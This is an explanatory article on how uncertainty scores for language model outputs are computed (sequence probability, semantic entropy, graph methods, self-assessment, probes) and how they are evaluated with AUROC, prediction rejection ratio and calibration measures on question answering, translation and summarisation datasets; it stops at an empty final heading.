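# Comparing uncertainty estimates for language models on question answering, translation and summarisation benchmarks

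## What an uncertainty score for generated text is

An uncertainty score is a number given to a language model's text that is higher when the text is more likely to be wrong or poor. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute one, all meant to help someone decide whether to use the text.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" It correctly answered "Portugal". A quiz app that has only the question and the answer can't check whether the answer is right, but it still has to show it or withhold it. With an uncertainty score, the app's developer can set a threshold, show the answers that score below it, and drop the rest or send them to a person. This is called selective prediction, and it can make the displayed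 answers much more accurate. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) tested LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, on TriviaQA, a large collection of questions from trivia enthusiasts. The model got about 62% right overall and around 90% right on the half of the questions where its uncertainty was lowest.

Researchers test whether a score deserves that kind of trust on questions with known answers. The dataset supplies a reference (here, "Portugal"), and a correctness function compares the model's output with it and returns right or wrong, or a grade on a scale. This function may be a rule about overlapping words, another language model or a human annotator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that the choice strongly affects an experiment's conclusions. Researchers then measure how well the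 score ranks good outputs ahead of bad ones (with AUROC or the prediction rejection ratio) or how closely a stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are right (with the expected calibration error). The reference is used only to grade outputs, and the score must be computed without it because no reference is available in real use.

Confidence is the opposite of uncertainty, so it is high when uncertainty is low. Lin and colleagues make a finer distinction, which helps with their formulas. They use "uncertainty" for a property of the question, how widely the model's possible answers vary, and "confidence" for a property of one particular answer.

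### Why text is harder than a label

A classifier picks from a fixed list of mutually exclusive labels. For example, an image in class 17 is not also in class 29 (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023, *Semantic Uncertainty*). The probability the classifier gives to its chosen label can therefore serve directly as a confidence score.

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words often three or four characters long, and it produces a new set of probabilities for each token. A one-word answer may have one or two of these sets and a summary thirty or more, so scoring the whole text requires a way to combine them into a single number. The tokens also depend on one another. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that a false claim early in an output can lead to more false claims later.

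A model can also spread its probability over different wordings of the same answer. It might split it between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", much as it would between Paris and Rome if it were uncertain about the answer, even though the difference in wording doesn't matter to a reader.

Sometimes even the meaning can vary without any error. Two people who summarise the same document will keep different details, and both summaries may be good. For such tasks, "correct" means good by the standard set in the correctness function.

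### Scores from the token probabilities

The cheapest scores use only what the model computes anyway while it writes. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens of its output, each one conditional on the input and on the tokens before it. Their product is the sequence probability:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

As an uncertainty method this goes by the name of maximum sequence probability (MSP), and the score is 1 − P.

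*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" and answers "density of an object". Suppose each word is one token and the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented numbers). The product is 0.065, so the MSP score is 0.935, which indicates high uncertainty even though the answer is correct. Most of that uncertainty comes from "of", where the model could just as well have stopped or phrased the answer differently.

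Length causes trouble too. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.66 and a thirty-token answer one of 0.04. Those lengths are realistic: Vashurin and colleagues count about 4 tokens in the average TriviaQA reference and about 30 in the average reference from XSum, a news summarisation dataset. Perplexity removes the effect by averaging the log-probabilities before turning them back:

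perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Both of the 0.9-per-token outputs now get 1.11. The "density" answer gets 1.98, roughly what it would get if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens at each step. However, Kuhn and colleagues interpret averaging as a claim that longer outputs are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes about right and sometimes false. When the reference is a short phrase, a long, rambling answer may well be a bad sign, but perplexity does not take length into account.

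Mean token entropy also uses the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The score averages this entropy over the positions in the output. If the model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.6, MSP and perplexity are the same whether the other 0.4 is all on "Spain" or spread over a hundred tokens, but the entropy is higher when it is spread out.

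### Scores from several samples

None of these scores can separate doubt about wording from doubt about meaning. Sample-diversity methods try to do this by randomly sampling several outputs for the same input and measuring how much they disagree. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced.

It has three steps. First, draw a number of outputs, say ten. Next, sort them into groups that share a meaning. Two outputs go into the same group if each entails the other, and a much smaller model trained for natural language inference (judging whether one text follows from another) makes that call. It sees the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own does not assert anything. Last, take the entropy over the groups:

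semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the meaning groups c

The original method calculates P(c) by adding up the sequence probabilities of the outputs in the group. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a discrete version in which P(c) is the group's share of the samples. This version requires no probabilities from the model and performed about as well.

The discrete version is easy to do by hand. Imagine ten answers to the fado question, all worded differently, of which six mean Portugal, three mean Spain and one means Italy. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

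- Portugal: −0.6 × ln 0.6 = 0.31
- Spain: −0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.36
- Italy: −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.23

The sum is about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Without grouping by meaning, each of the ten different strings would have a share of 0.1, and the sum would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten strings meant Portugal, the sum would still be 2.30 nats without grouping, but zero with it.

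Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable, because the name covers more than one formula. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging −ln P(c) over the groups, so a group with one member counts as much as a group with six. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1 and weight each group by its probability, as in the sum above. For groups with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unweighted average is 1.34 and the weighted sum is 0.90.

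The grouping can also be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. Farquhar and colleagues describe a typical error, in which the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and generated "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Their program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

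Grouping forces a yes or no on every pair of answers, and some pairs don't suit either. Lin and colleagues give the case of a question about Zeus to which a model might reply "Olympia" or "Greece", answers that are neither the same nor completely different. Their similarity-graph methods keep the in-between values. For m sampled answers they compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair, either from the words the two share or from the probability that one entails the other. Each answer becomes a point in a graph, and the similarities are the strengths of the links. The degree of an answer is the sum of its links, counting the link to itself, and the degree matrix (DegMat) is the table that holds these degrees. The uncertainty score is

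DegMat = 1 − (sum of all degrees) / m²

or, in other words, the average distance between two answers. Try it on the ten fado answers, with a similarity of 1 inside a group and 0 across groups. The six Portugal answers have degree 6, the three Spain answers degree 3 and the Italy answer degree 1, which makes 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 and a score of 0.54. Ten unrelated answers would score 0.90. An answer's own degree divided by m also gives a confidence for that one answer: 0.6 for Portugal, 0.3 for Spain, 0.1 for Italy. Selective prediction needs something like this, because what the app shows or withholds is a single answer.

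Other scores summarise the same graph differently. One adds up terms from the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the links, and the sum behaves like a fractional count of meanings. With ten answers to each question, Lin and colleagues got a score slightly above 2 for a question about the name of Roger Waters's band and almost 6 for one about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Kernel language entropy, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) places in the same family, is high when the graph splits into many separate clusters. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice among their graph summaries.

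All of these methods miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. A model that has learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer each time, and its samples will agree as closely as if the answer were right. Samples can also vary for two different reasons. The model may lack knowledge (epistemic uncertainty, which better training can reduce), or the input may have several valid outputs (aleatoric uncertainty, which no training removes). For example, a question about the year of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win had two valid answers as of 2023, 2017 by season and 2018 by date. Most scores, including DegMat and semantic entropy, rise in both cases, so a sentence with five good translations can score as uncertain as a guess.

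### Weighting by relevance: SAR

In the "density of an object" example one unimportant word spoiled the score. Duan and colleagues built their method, SAR (for Shifting Attention to Relevance), around that problem. They delete each token in turn and use a sentence-similarity model to see how far the meaning moves:

relevance of a token = 1 − similarity(text with the token, text without it)

Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, and the token-level score is a weighted average:

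TokenSAR = −(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ)

Suppose "density" gets a weight of 0.7, "object" 0.2, and "of" and "an" 0.05 each (these weights are also invented). The score is then 0.24. With equal weights, the score is the logarithm of perplexity, which is 0.68 here. Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested OPT-13B, an older open model, on CoQA. Most tokens had low relevance, and together those tokens accounted for most of the measured uncertainty.

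The full method does something similar across samples. For each sampled output s it adds support from the other samples s′, in proportion to their similarity to s:

score of s = −ln( p(s) + (1/t) × Σ similarity(s, s′) × p(s′) )

Here p is exp(−TokenSAR) rather than the plain sequence probability, and SAR is the average of these scores over all the samples. Duan and colleagues set the constant t to 0.001 in their experiments, which multiplies the neighbours' contribution by a thousand, so a sample's score depends mostly on how closely the other samples resemble it. This is similar to semantic entropy but without hard groups. They dropped the groups because the entailment decisions used to form them were often poor. On 120 questions with answers averaging more than 20 tokens, they judged about 36.7% of those decisions undesirable.

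### Asking the model, or reading its hidden states

Self-assessment methods go straight to the model. P(True), from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, puts the question and the proposed answer back into a prompt and asks whether the answer is true or false. The uncertainty score is

1 − (the probability the model gives to "True")

Self-assessment takes one answer and one further pass through the model. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, and that self-assessment improves when the prompt also lists several other answers the model sampled. Farquhar and colleagues' version includes those alternatives and up to 20 worked examples already marked true or false, so it uses some graded data.

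Verbalised confidence is simpler still, because the prompt just asks the model how confident it is. Vashurin and colleagues tested several variants, in which the model gives its answer and its confidence together or in separate turns, offers several guesses, reasons first, or picks from a list of phrases that the researchers convert to numbers. The method works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it tracks accuracy. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model says it is "100% confident" in its answer for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, but the answer fails the fact-check.

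A supervised probe leaves the model's words aside and reads its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on their model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They call the result P(IK), for "I know". Farquhar and colleagues used a lighter variant, a logistic regression on the final hidden state h:

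confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting w and b requires questions on which the correctness function has already marked the model's answers right or wrong. MSP, semantic entropy, DegMat and SAR don't require these labels.

### What each method needs

Users often have to choose an uncertainty score based on their access to the model rather than on the score's accuracy. A web service may return only the generated text, which rules out MSP and probes.

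| Method | Access to the model | Outputs per input | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, perplexity | probabilities of the chosen tokens | 1 | – |
| Mean token entropy | all token probabilities at each step | 1 | – |
| Semantic entropy | token probabilities; text only for the discrete version | 10 | entailment model |
| DegMat | text only | 20 in the original tests | entailment model or word overlap |
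| SAR | token probabilities | 5 or 10 | sentence-similarity model |
| P(True) | probability of "True" | 1, plus a second pass; more if the prompt lists alternatives | optional graded examples |
| Verbalised confidence | text only | 1, in one or two turns | – |
| Supervised probe | hidden states | 1 | graded training examples |

The sample counts are more convention than requirement. Lin and colleagues found that three samples already gave a large gain over no rejection, and that more samples usually helped further. Sampling does need some randomness, because if the model always takes its most likely token, every sample is identical and sample-diversity scores are useless. Too much randomness also hurts, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at an intermediate sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0.5.

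Generating the samples takes most of the time. Duan and colleagues measured 5.28 seconds for plain entropy over five outputs and 6.78 seconds for semantic entropy, which also compares the outputs' meanings.

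## How an uncertainty method is scored

A score can rank outputs well without giving accurate percentages. The quiz app from the fado example needs only the ranking, because its developer can set the threshold at any point on any scale. An app that shows a percentage beside each answer also needs the percentages to be accurate, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right.

Researchers call these two properties ranking (or discrimination) and calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures of each, plus a seventh for the errors that remain among accepted answers. Four measures are enough to understand most comparisons: AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio for ranking, and expected calibration error and mean squared error for calibration.

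A small invented example illustrates all four. A model has answered five questions, and an uncertainty method has ranked the answers from least to most uncertain, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. In that order, the correctness function marks them right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Correctness functions make mistakes too, but for now we treat these marks as the truth.

### AUROC

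AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the lower uncertainty. Suppose five answers are sorted from lowest to highest uncertainty, and only the third and fifth are wrong. The three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The first two answers have lower uncertainty than both wrong ones, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. The fourth has lower uncertainty than the fifth but higher than the third, which adds one more. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

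AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged by mistake as the threshold on the uncertainty score varies. This area equals the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score, with a tie counting as half.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score is informative but ranks answers in reverse. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the model Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. One score based on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.18. After they trained a small network on graded answers to convert the score into a confidence, the AUROC rose to 0.82, about what reversing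 the original score would give.

### The prediction rejection ratio

PRR measures what selective prediction gains. The recipe, which *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out for programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, is to reject the most uncertain outputs step by step and average the quality of those that remain. For the five answers, quality is 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

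| Outputs rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This method | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.803 |
| Perfect order | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.870 |
| Random order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |

The second rejection hurts the method, because it throws out the right answer in fourth place and keeps the wrong one in third. A perfect order, often called the oracle, would reject both wrong answers first. Random rejection leaves the average where it was. PRR places the method between those two:

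PRR = (method − random) / (perfect − random) = (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600) = 0.75

The method achieved three quarters of the improvement that perfect rejection would have brought. A negative PRR means rejecting outputs at random would have worked better.

Some papers report the 0.803 by itself, as the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). AUARC depends heavily on how accurate the model is. Ou and colleagues measured an AUARC of only 0.27 for DegMat with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that got most TriviaQA questions wrong, even though DegMat's AUROC was a respectable 0.70.

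### Where the rejection stops

Many published PRR values cover only part of the curve. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, stop at 50% rejection so that very heavy rejection can't inflate the quality figures. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the same limit, on the grounds that rejecting more than half the outputs would be impractical in most real applications. *ReDAct* (2026), which is about AI agents, also stops at 50%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* covers the whole range from 0 to 100%.

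The choice matters a great deal. Half of five is two and a half, so a 50% limit allows two rejections. Averaging the first three columns of the table gives 0.672 for the method and 0.783 for the perfect order, and

PRR up to 50% = (0.672 − 0.600) / (0.783 − 0.600) = 0.39

The same ranking of the same answers has gone from 0.75 to 0.39.

LM-Polygraph is the library behind the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* rounds half of five down to two, so it averages only two points of the curve, one before any rejection and one after the first. The method and the perfect order are still equal at both points, so the five answers get a PRR of 1.0. With 2,000 outputs, the calculation still misses one point, but that is one in about a thousand and makes no practical difference. The code names the full version "prr" and the shortened one "prr_0.5",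 so anyone with the result files can tell which one a table reports.

The limit also makes the score ignore the order of the outputs that are never rejected, and a larger test set doesn't fix this. Suppose the method had ranked the outputs, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, right, right, wrong, so that the answer it rates least uncertain is an error. The kept accuracy after zero, one and two rejections is still 0.60, 0.75 and 0.67, and the PRR up to 50% is still 0.39, but the full PRR falls from 0.75 to −0.36. This may not matter to someone who plans to reject a fifth of the outputs, but someone who plans to publish only the safest tenth should want the full curve or, better still, the accuracy of that tenth.

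*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes another version of PRR, defined by Malinin in 2019, in which random rejection produces a line that falls steadily instead of staying flat. The line falls because the remaining errors are counted as a share of all outputs, including the rejected ones. The five answers then score 0.67. When grades are only right or wrong, this version equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The flat-line version can't be calculated from AUROC in this way, because it gives extra weight to mistakes among the most confident outputs, which stay in the average longest.

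### Expected calibration error and mean squared error

ECE sorts the outputs into bins by confidence. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, and it weights each gap by the bin's share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Srey and colleagues use ten equal-width bins, a common choice. Two bins are enough for five answers, one for confidences up to 0.5 and one for those above 0.5.

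- Upper bin (0.9, 0.8, 0.7): average confidence 0.80, accuracy 2/3, gap 0.13, share 3/5
- Lower bin (0.4, 0.2): average confidence 0.30, accuracy 1/2, gap 0.20, share 2/5

Each bin contributes 0.08, so the ECE is 0.16. The method is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower bin, but ECE does not measure the direction of the error.

With ten bins, each answer would be in its own bin and the ECE would be 0.36, even though the method is the same. The accuracy in a bin with one answer is either 0% or 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is nearly always large. This makes an ECE from a few hundred outputs hard to compare with one from many thousands, and any ECE is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of bins.

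The mean squared error needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each output's confidence and its quality:

MSE = (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.19

An uncertainty method can be scored by the mean squared difference between its confidence and the quality grade of each output. When the grades are simply right or wrong, this is the Brier score, an old measure from weather forecasting. Vashurin and colleagues chose the squared difference for their LM-Polygraph benchmark, where quality is often a grade between 0 and 1. For example, a translation with a grade of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.80 contributes 0.05 squared, or 0.0025.

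MSE can be low simply because the grades hardly vary. A baseline that gives every output the same confidence, equal to the average quality, has an MSE equal to the variance of the grades. That is 0.24 if 60% of answers are right and about 0.04 if 96% are. A method with an MSE of 0.04 on the easier task would therefore show no skill at telling one answer from another, so it makes sense to report the constant baseline's MSE next to the method's.

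### Same order, different numbers

AUROC and PRR use only the order of the outputs. Any change to the scores that preserves the order leaves both exactly as they were, while ECE and MSE can go anywhere. Here are the five answers again, still in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, with four sets of confidences:

| Confidences | AUROC | Full PRR | ECE, two bins | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
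| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 for all five | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The second row is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right. The third row's average confidence is exactly 0.60, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy when all five answers are in one bin. The first three rows give the same results for selective prediction, provided the developer adjusts the threshold to match the scores.

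The last row gives every answer the base rate as its confidence. Its ECE is perfect, even though identical confidences can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Srey and colleagues give this case as the reason to report both kinds of measure. The original confidences have a better (lower) MSE than the constant, 0.19 against 0.24, because MSE depends on how well a method separates right from wrong as well as on getting the average level right.

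The PRR of 0.00 in that row is an average over all the ways to break the ties. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* instead keeps tied outputs in the order of the input file. This hardly matters for a score with many decimals. But a score that counts the distinct meanings among ten samples has at most ten values, so ties can shift its PRR if the file lists easy questions first.

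In practice, scores are routinely transformed in ways that preserve their order. The previous section gave the MSP score as 1 − P, but LM-Polygraph computes −ln P, which changes the score for the "density of an object" answer from 0.935 to 2.74. Both forms rank outputs identically, so they have the same AUROC and PRR, but ECE is meaningless for a "confidence" of 1 − 2.74, which is negative. Computing an ECE for such a score requires a calibration map that first converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so the result depends on both the score and the map.

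Srey and colleagues show that ECE can change substantially while AUROC stays the same. They tested Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA before and after applying their trained network. For verbalised confidence, ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.02 while AUROC stayed at 0.65. The stated percentages were much closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. For a score called Energy, which is calculated from the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, the network made ECE worse, from 0.07 to 0.13, and AUROC stayed at 0.80.

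### Which measure for which task

AUROC requires a right-or-wrong label for every output. This suits short factual answers, but translations and summaries are usually graded on a scale, so researchers must choose a threshold above which an output counts as right. Vashurin and colleagues object that this choice has been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers incomparable.

The five-output example supports their point. Suppose the outputs are translations and their grades, in order of rising uncertainty, are 0.90, 0.86, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.70. A cut at 0.80 gives the same pattern as before (right, right, wrong, right, wrong) and an AUROC of 0.83. With a cut at 0.75, only the last translation is wrong, and with a cut at 0.85, only the first two are right. The AUROC is 1 in both cases. The method made one mistake, which was to rate the 0.78 translation as less uncertain than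 the 0.84 one, and this lowers the AUROC only if the cut falls between those two grades.

PRR uses the grades directly. Averaged over zero to four rejections, the mean grade of the remaining outputs is 0.858 for the method, 0.862 for the perfect order and 0.816 for random rejection, which gives a PRR of 0.91. The misplaced pair lowers PRR slightly, in proportion to the difference between the two grades. This is the main reason to use PRR for translation and summarisation. For long answers, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* applies a threshold of 0.5 to the grades for AUROC and uses the original grades for PRR.

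A method can have a high PRR and still bring little benefit. In the translation example, even perfect rejection would raise the average grade by less than 0.05, and the PRR of 0.91 is the share of that gain the method achieves. Anyone deciding whether to use selective prediction needs to know the quality of the outputs kept at a rejection rate they can accept. If they will also show confidences to users, they need a calibration measure as well, ECE for right-or-wrong answers and MSE for grades.

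### How precise the results are

An AUROC comes from a limited number of questions, and a fresh set of questions would give a somewhat different value. The precision depends mostly on the smaller group, which for a strong model is the wrong answers. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error in 1982. With A for the AUROC, m for the number of wrong answers and n for the number of right ones:

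SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (m × n)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

At an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. Vashurin and colleagues use at most 2,000 questions from nearly all of their datasets. If a model gets half of 2,000 questions right, m and n are both 1,000 and the standard error is 0.01. If it gets 96% right, there are only 80 wrong answers and the standard error is 0.03. The formula makes an assumption about how the scores are distributed and treats the two groups differently. Swapping m and n in the second case gives 0.02, so the standard error there is roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

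A rough 95% range is two standard errors either way. At 50% accuracy, the range is 0.78 to 0.82. At 96% accuracy, using the larger figure, it is 0.74 to 0.86, which is wide enough to cover many of the differences between methods that papers report as improvements. The problem grows as models get better at a benchmark, because there are fewer errors to detect.

Resampling gives similar results without the formula. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses the bootstrap, which here draws 1,000 new test sets from the original, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. For MSP on Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation of AUROC was about 0.01 on a dataset with 752 good outputs and 1,207 bad ones. It was 0.04 on another dataset of almost the same size, where only 72 outputs were good, so having few good outputs has the same effect as having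 few bad ones. Ou and colleagues found a similar contrast for MSP on Qwen3-1.7B, with an AUROC of 67.6 ± 0.65 points on TriviaQA and 47.3 ± 5.0 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The model got nearly all of the GSM8K problems wrong when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

PRR has this problem too. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers it partly because dividing by the oracle's gain makes it resilient to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. The division does keep the meaning of 0 and 1 the same at any base rate, but the oracle's gain shrinks as accuracy rises. Over the full curve, perfect rejection raises the average accuracy of the kept answers from 0.50 to 0.85 for a model that is right half the time, and from 0.96 to 0.999 for one that is right 96% of the time. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 0.35 magnifies any noise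 in the numerator. In the bootstrap results for Llama 2 7B, the PRR of MSP on the dataset with 72 good outputs was 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

A comparison between two methods can be more precise than their separate results suggest. If both are tested on the same outputs, their scores are affected by the same hard questions and lucky guesses, so part of this noise cancels when the second method's AUROC is subtracted from the first's. To benefit from this, the bootstrap must draw the same questions for both methods in each resample and record the difference in AUROC. If the middle 95% of these differences is entirely above zero, the first method's lead is unlikely to be due to the particular questions in the test set.

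## Why the same few datasets are used

Papers that compare uncertainty scores repeatedly use TriviaQA, CoQA, XSum and the WMT test sets, which come from the yearly competitions of the Workshop on Machine Translation. This selection formed in stages, without anyone designing it as a set. Researchers first used translation, then mainly question answering, and a software library later combined the two and added summarisation.

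### From rated translations to short answers

Early researchers studied whether a user could trust a machine translation without a correct one to compare it with. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried to judge this from the translation system's own token probabilities. Two of their scores, the average log-probability per token and the mean token entropy, are now standard baselines.

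The researchers needed human judgements of translation quality to test the scores. WMT had ratings for only a few hundred sentences per language pair, and the researchers couldn't run the systems that produced those translations, so they had no token probabilities to go with the ratings. They therefore collected their own ratings for 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of six language pairs. WMT used this data for its 2020 competition on predicting translation quality, as *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) describes.

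A human rating applies only to one system's translation, so each new model needs new ratings, whereas a reference translation can be reused for any model if a program can do the comparison. Malinin and Gales (2020) used references in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. They translated WMT's 2014 news test set into German and French and graded each sentence with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with the reference. They also tested speech recognition, which they graded by counting wrong words. Their best uncertainty scores reached a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.46 for German and 0.39 for French, but 0.66 to 0.72 for speech recognition.

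Malinin and Gales blamed much of the gap between translation and speech recognition on the grading. A good translation that shares few words with the reference gets a low BLEU score, so an uncertainty score that correctly rates it as safe is penalised. In speech recognition, by contrast, each recording has only one correct transcript. They thought human ratings would test translation better but cost more.

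Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on question answering partly because answers are easier to check than summaries, without paying people to judge them. Kadavath and colleagues had already used TriviaQA in 2022, with a private model of 52 billion parameters. Kuhn and colleagues added CoQA, so that the model answered TriviaQA questions from memory and CoQA questions from a passage. They took about 8,000 questions from each dataset and counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, was above 0.3. They used the public OPT models and released their code so that academic groups without large budgets could repeat the work.

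Lin and colleagues kept the same two datasets and added Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. Duan and colleagues also kept both and added science and medical questions.

Translation came back into use, along with summarisation, through the library LM-Polygraph. The paper that introduced it, *LM-Polygraph* (2023), used two datasets for each of three tasks: German and French into English from WMT 2014 for translation, Xsum and a collection of emails for summarisation, and CoQA and the simple reasoning exercises of bAbI for question answering. Vashurin and colleagues dropped the emails and bAbI from their larger benchmark and added TriviaQA, the exam questions of MMLU and the school mathematics of GSM8K. Later papers take datasets from that benchmark. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), for example, follows it in using XSum, and does so to test its method on longer outputs.

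### How far question answering dominates

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists how 14 papers tested their methods. Ten used only question answering, two used translation (the two from 2020 above), and one used fact checking. The remaining paper, the first on LM-Polygraph, used question answering, summarisation and translation, although the list omits translation. Only two of the 14 relied on human graders.

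A larger survey, *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It examined 40 papers on methods meant to help users decide when to trust a model. Of the 37 papers whose datasets it lists, 18 used TriviaQA, seven CoQA, two WMT data and one XSum. TriviaQA is therefore the closest to a standard dataset. WMT and XSum appear mostly in work that uses LM-Polygraph or follows its example.

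### The datasets side by side

The prompts and average lengths below are from Vashurin and colleagues. Lengths are in tokens, counted with Mistral 7B's tokenizer. A "5-shot" prompt includes five worked examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt includes none. AlignScore and COMET are models that grade an output by comparing it with the reference. The last column is an inference from how each task works, not a measurement.

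| Dataset | Task | Source text | Input length | Reference length | Usual prompt | Usual grader | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | recall a fact | none | 19 | 4.3 | 5-shot | ROUGE-L, AlignScore or LLM judge | whether the model knows the fact (epistemic) |
| CoQA | answer a question in a conversation | passage | 406 | 4 | passage and earlier questions with answers | ROUGE-L, AlignScore or LLM judge | what the passage implies, and how to word the answer |
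| WMT 2014 French–English, WMT 2019 German–English | translate a sentence | sentence | 49 and 53 | 33 and 34 | zero-shot | BLEU, COMET or AlignScore | which valid translation to choose (aleatoric) |
| XSum | summarise a news article in one sentence | article | 544 | 30 | zero-shot | ROUGE-L or AlignScore | which details to include (aleatoric) |

Datasets with longer outputs also take more compute. If outputs are as long as the references, sampling ten for each of 2,000 inputs generates about 86,000 tokens on TriviaQA and 608,000 on XSum.

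### Good reasons for the choice

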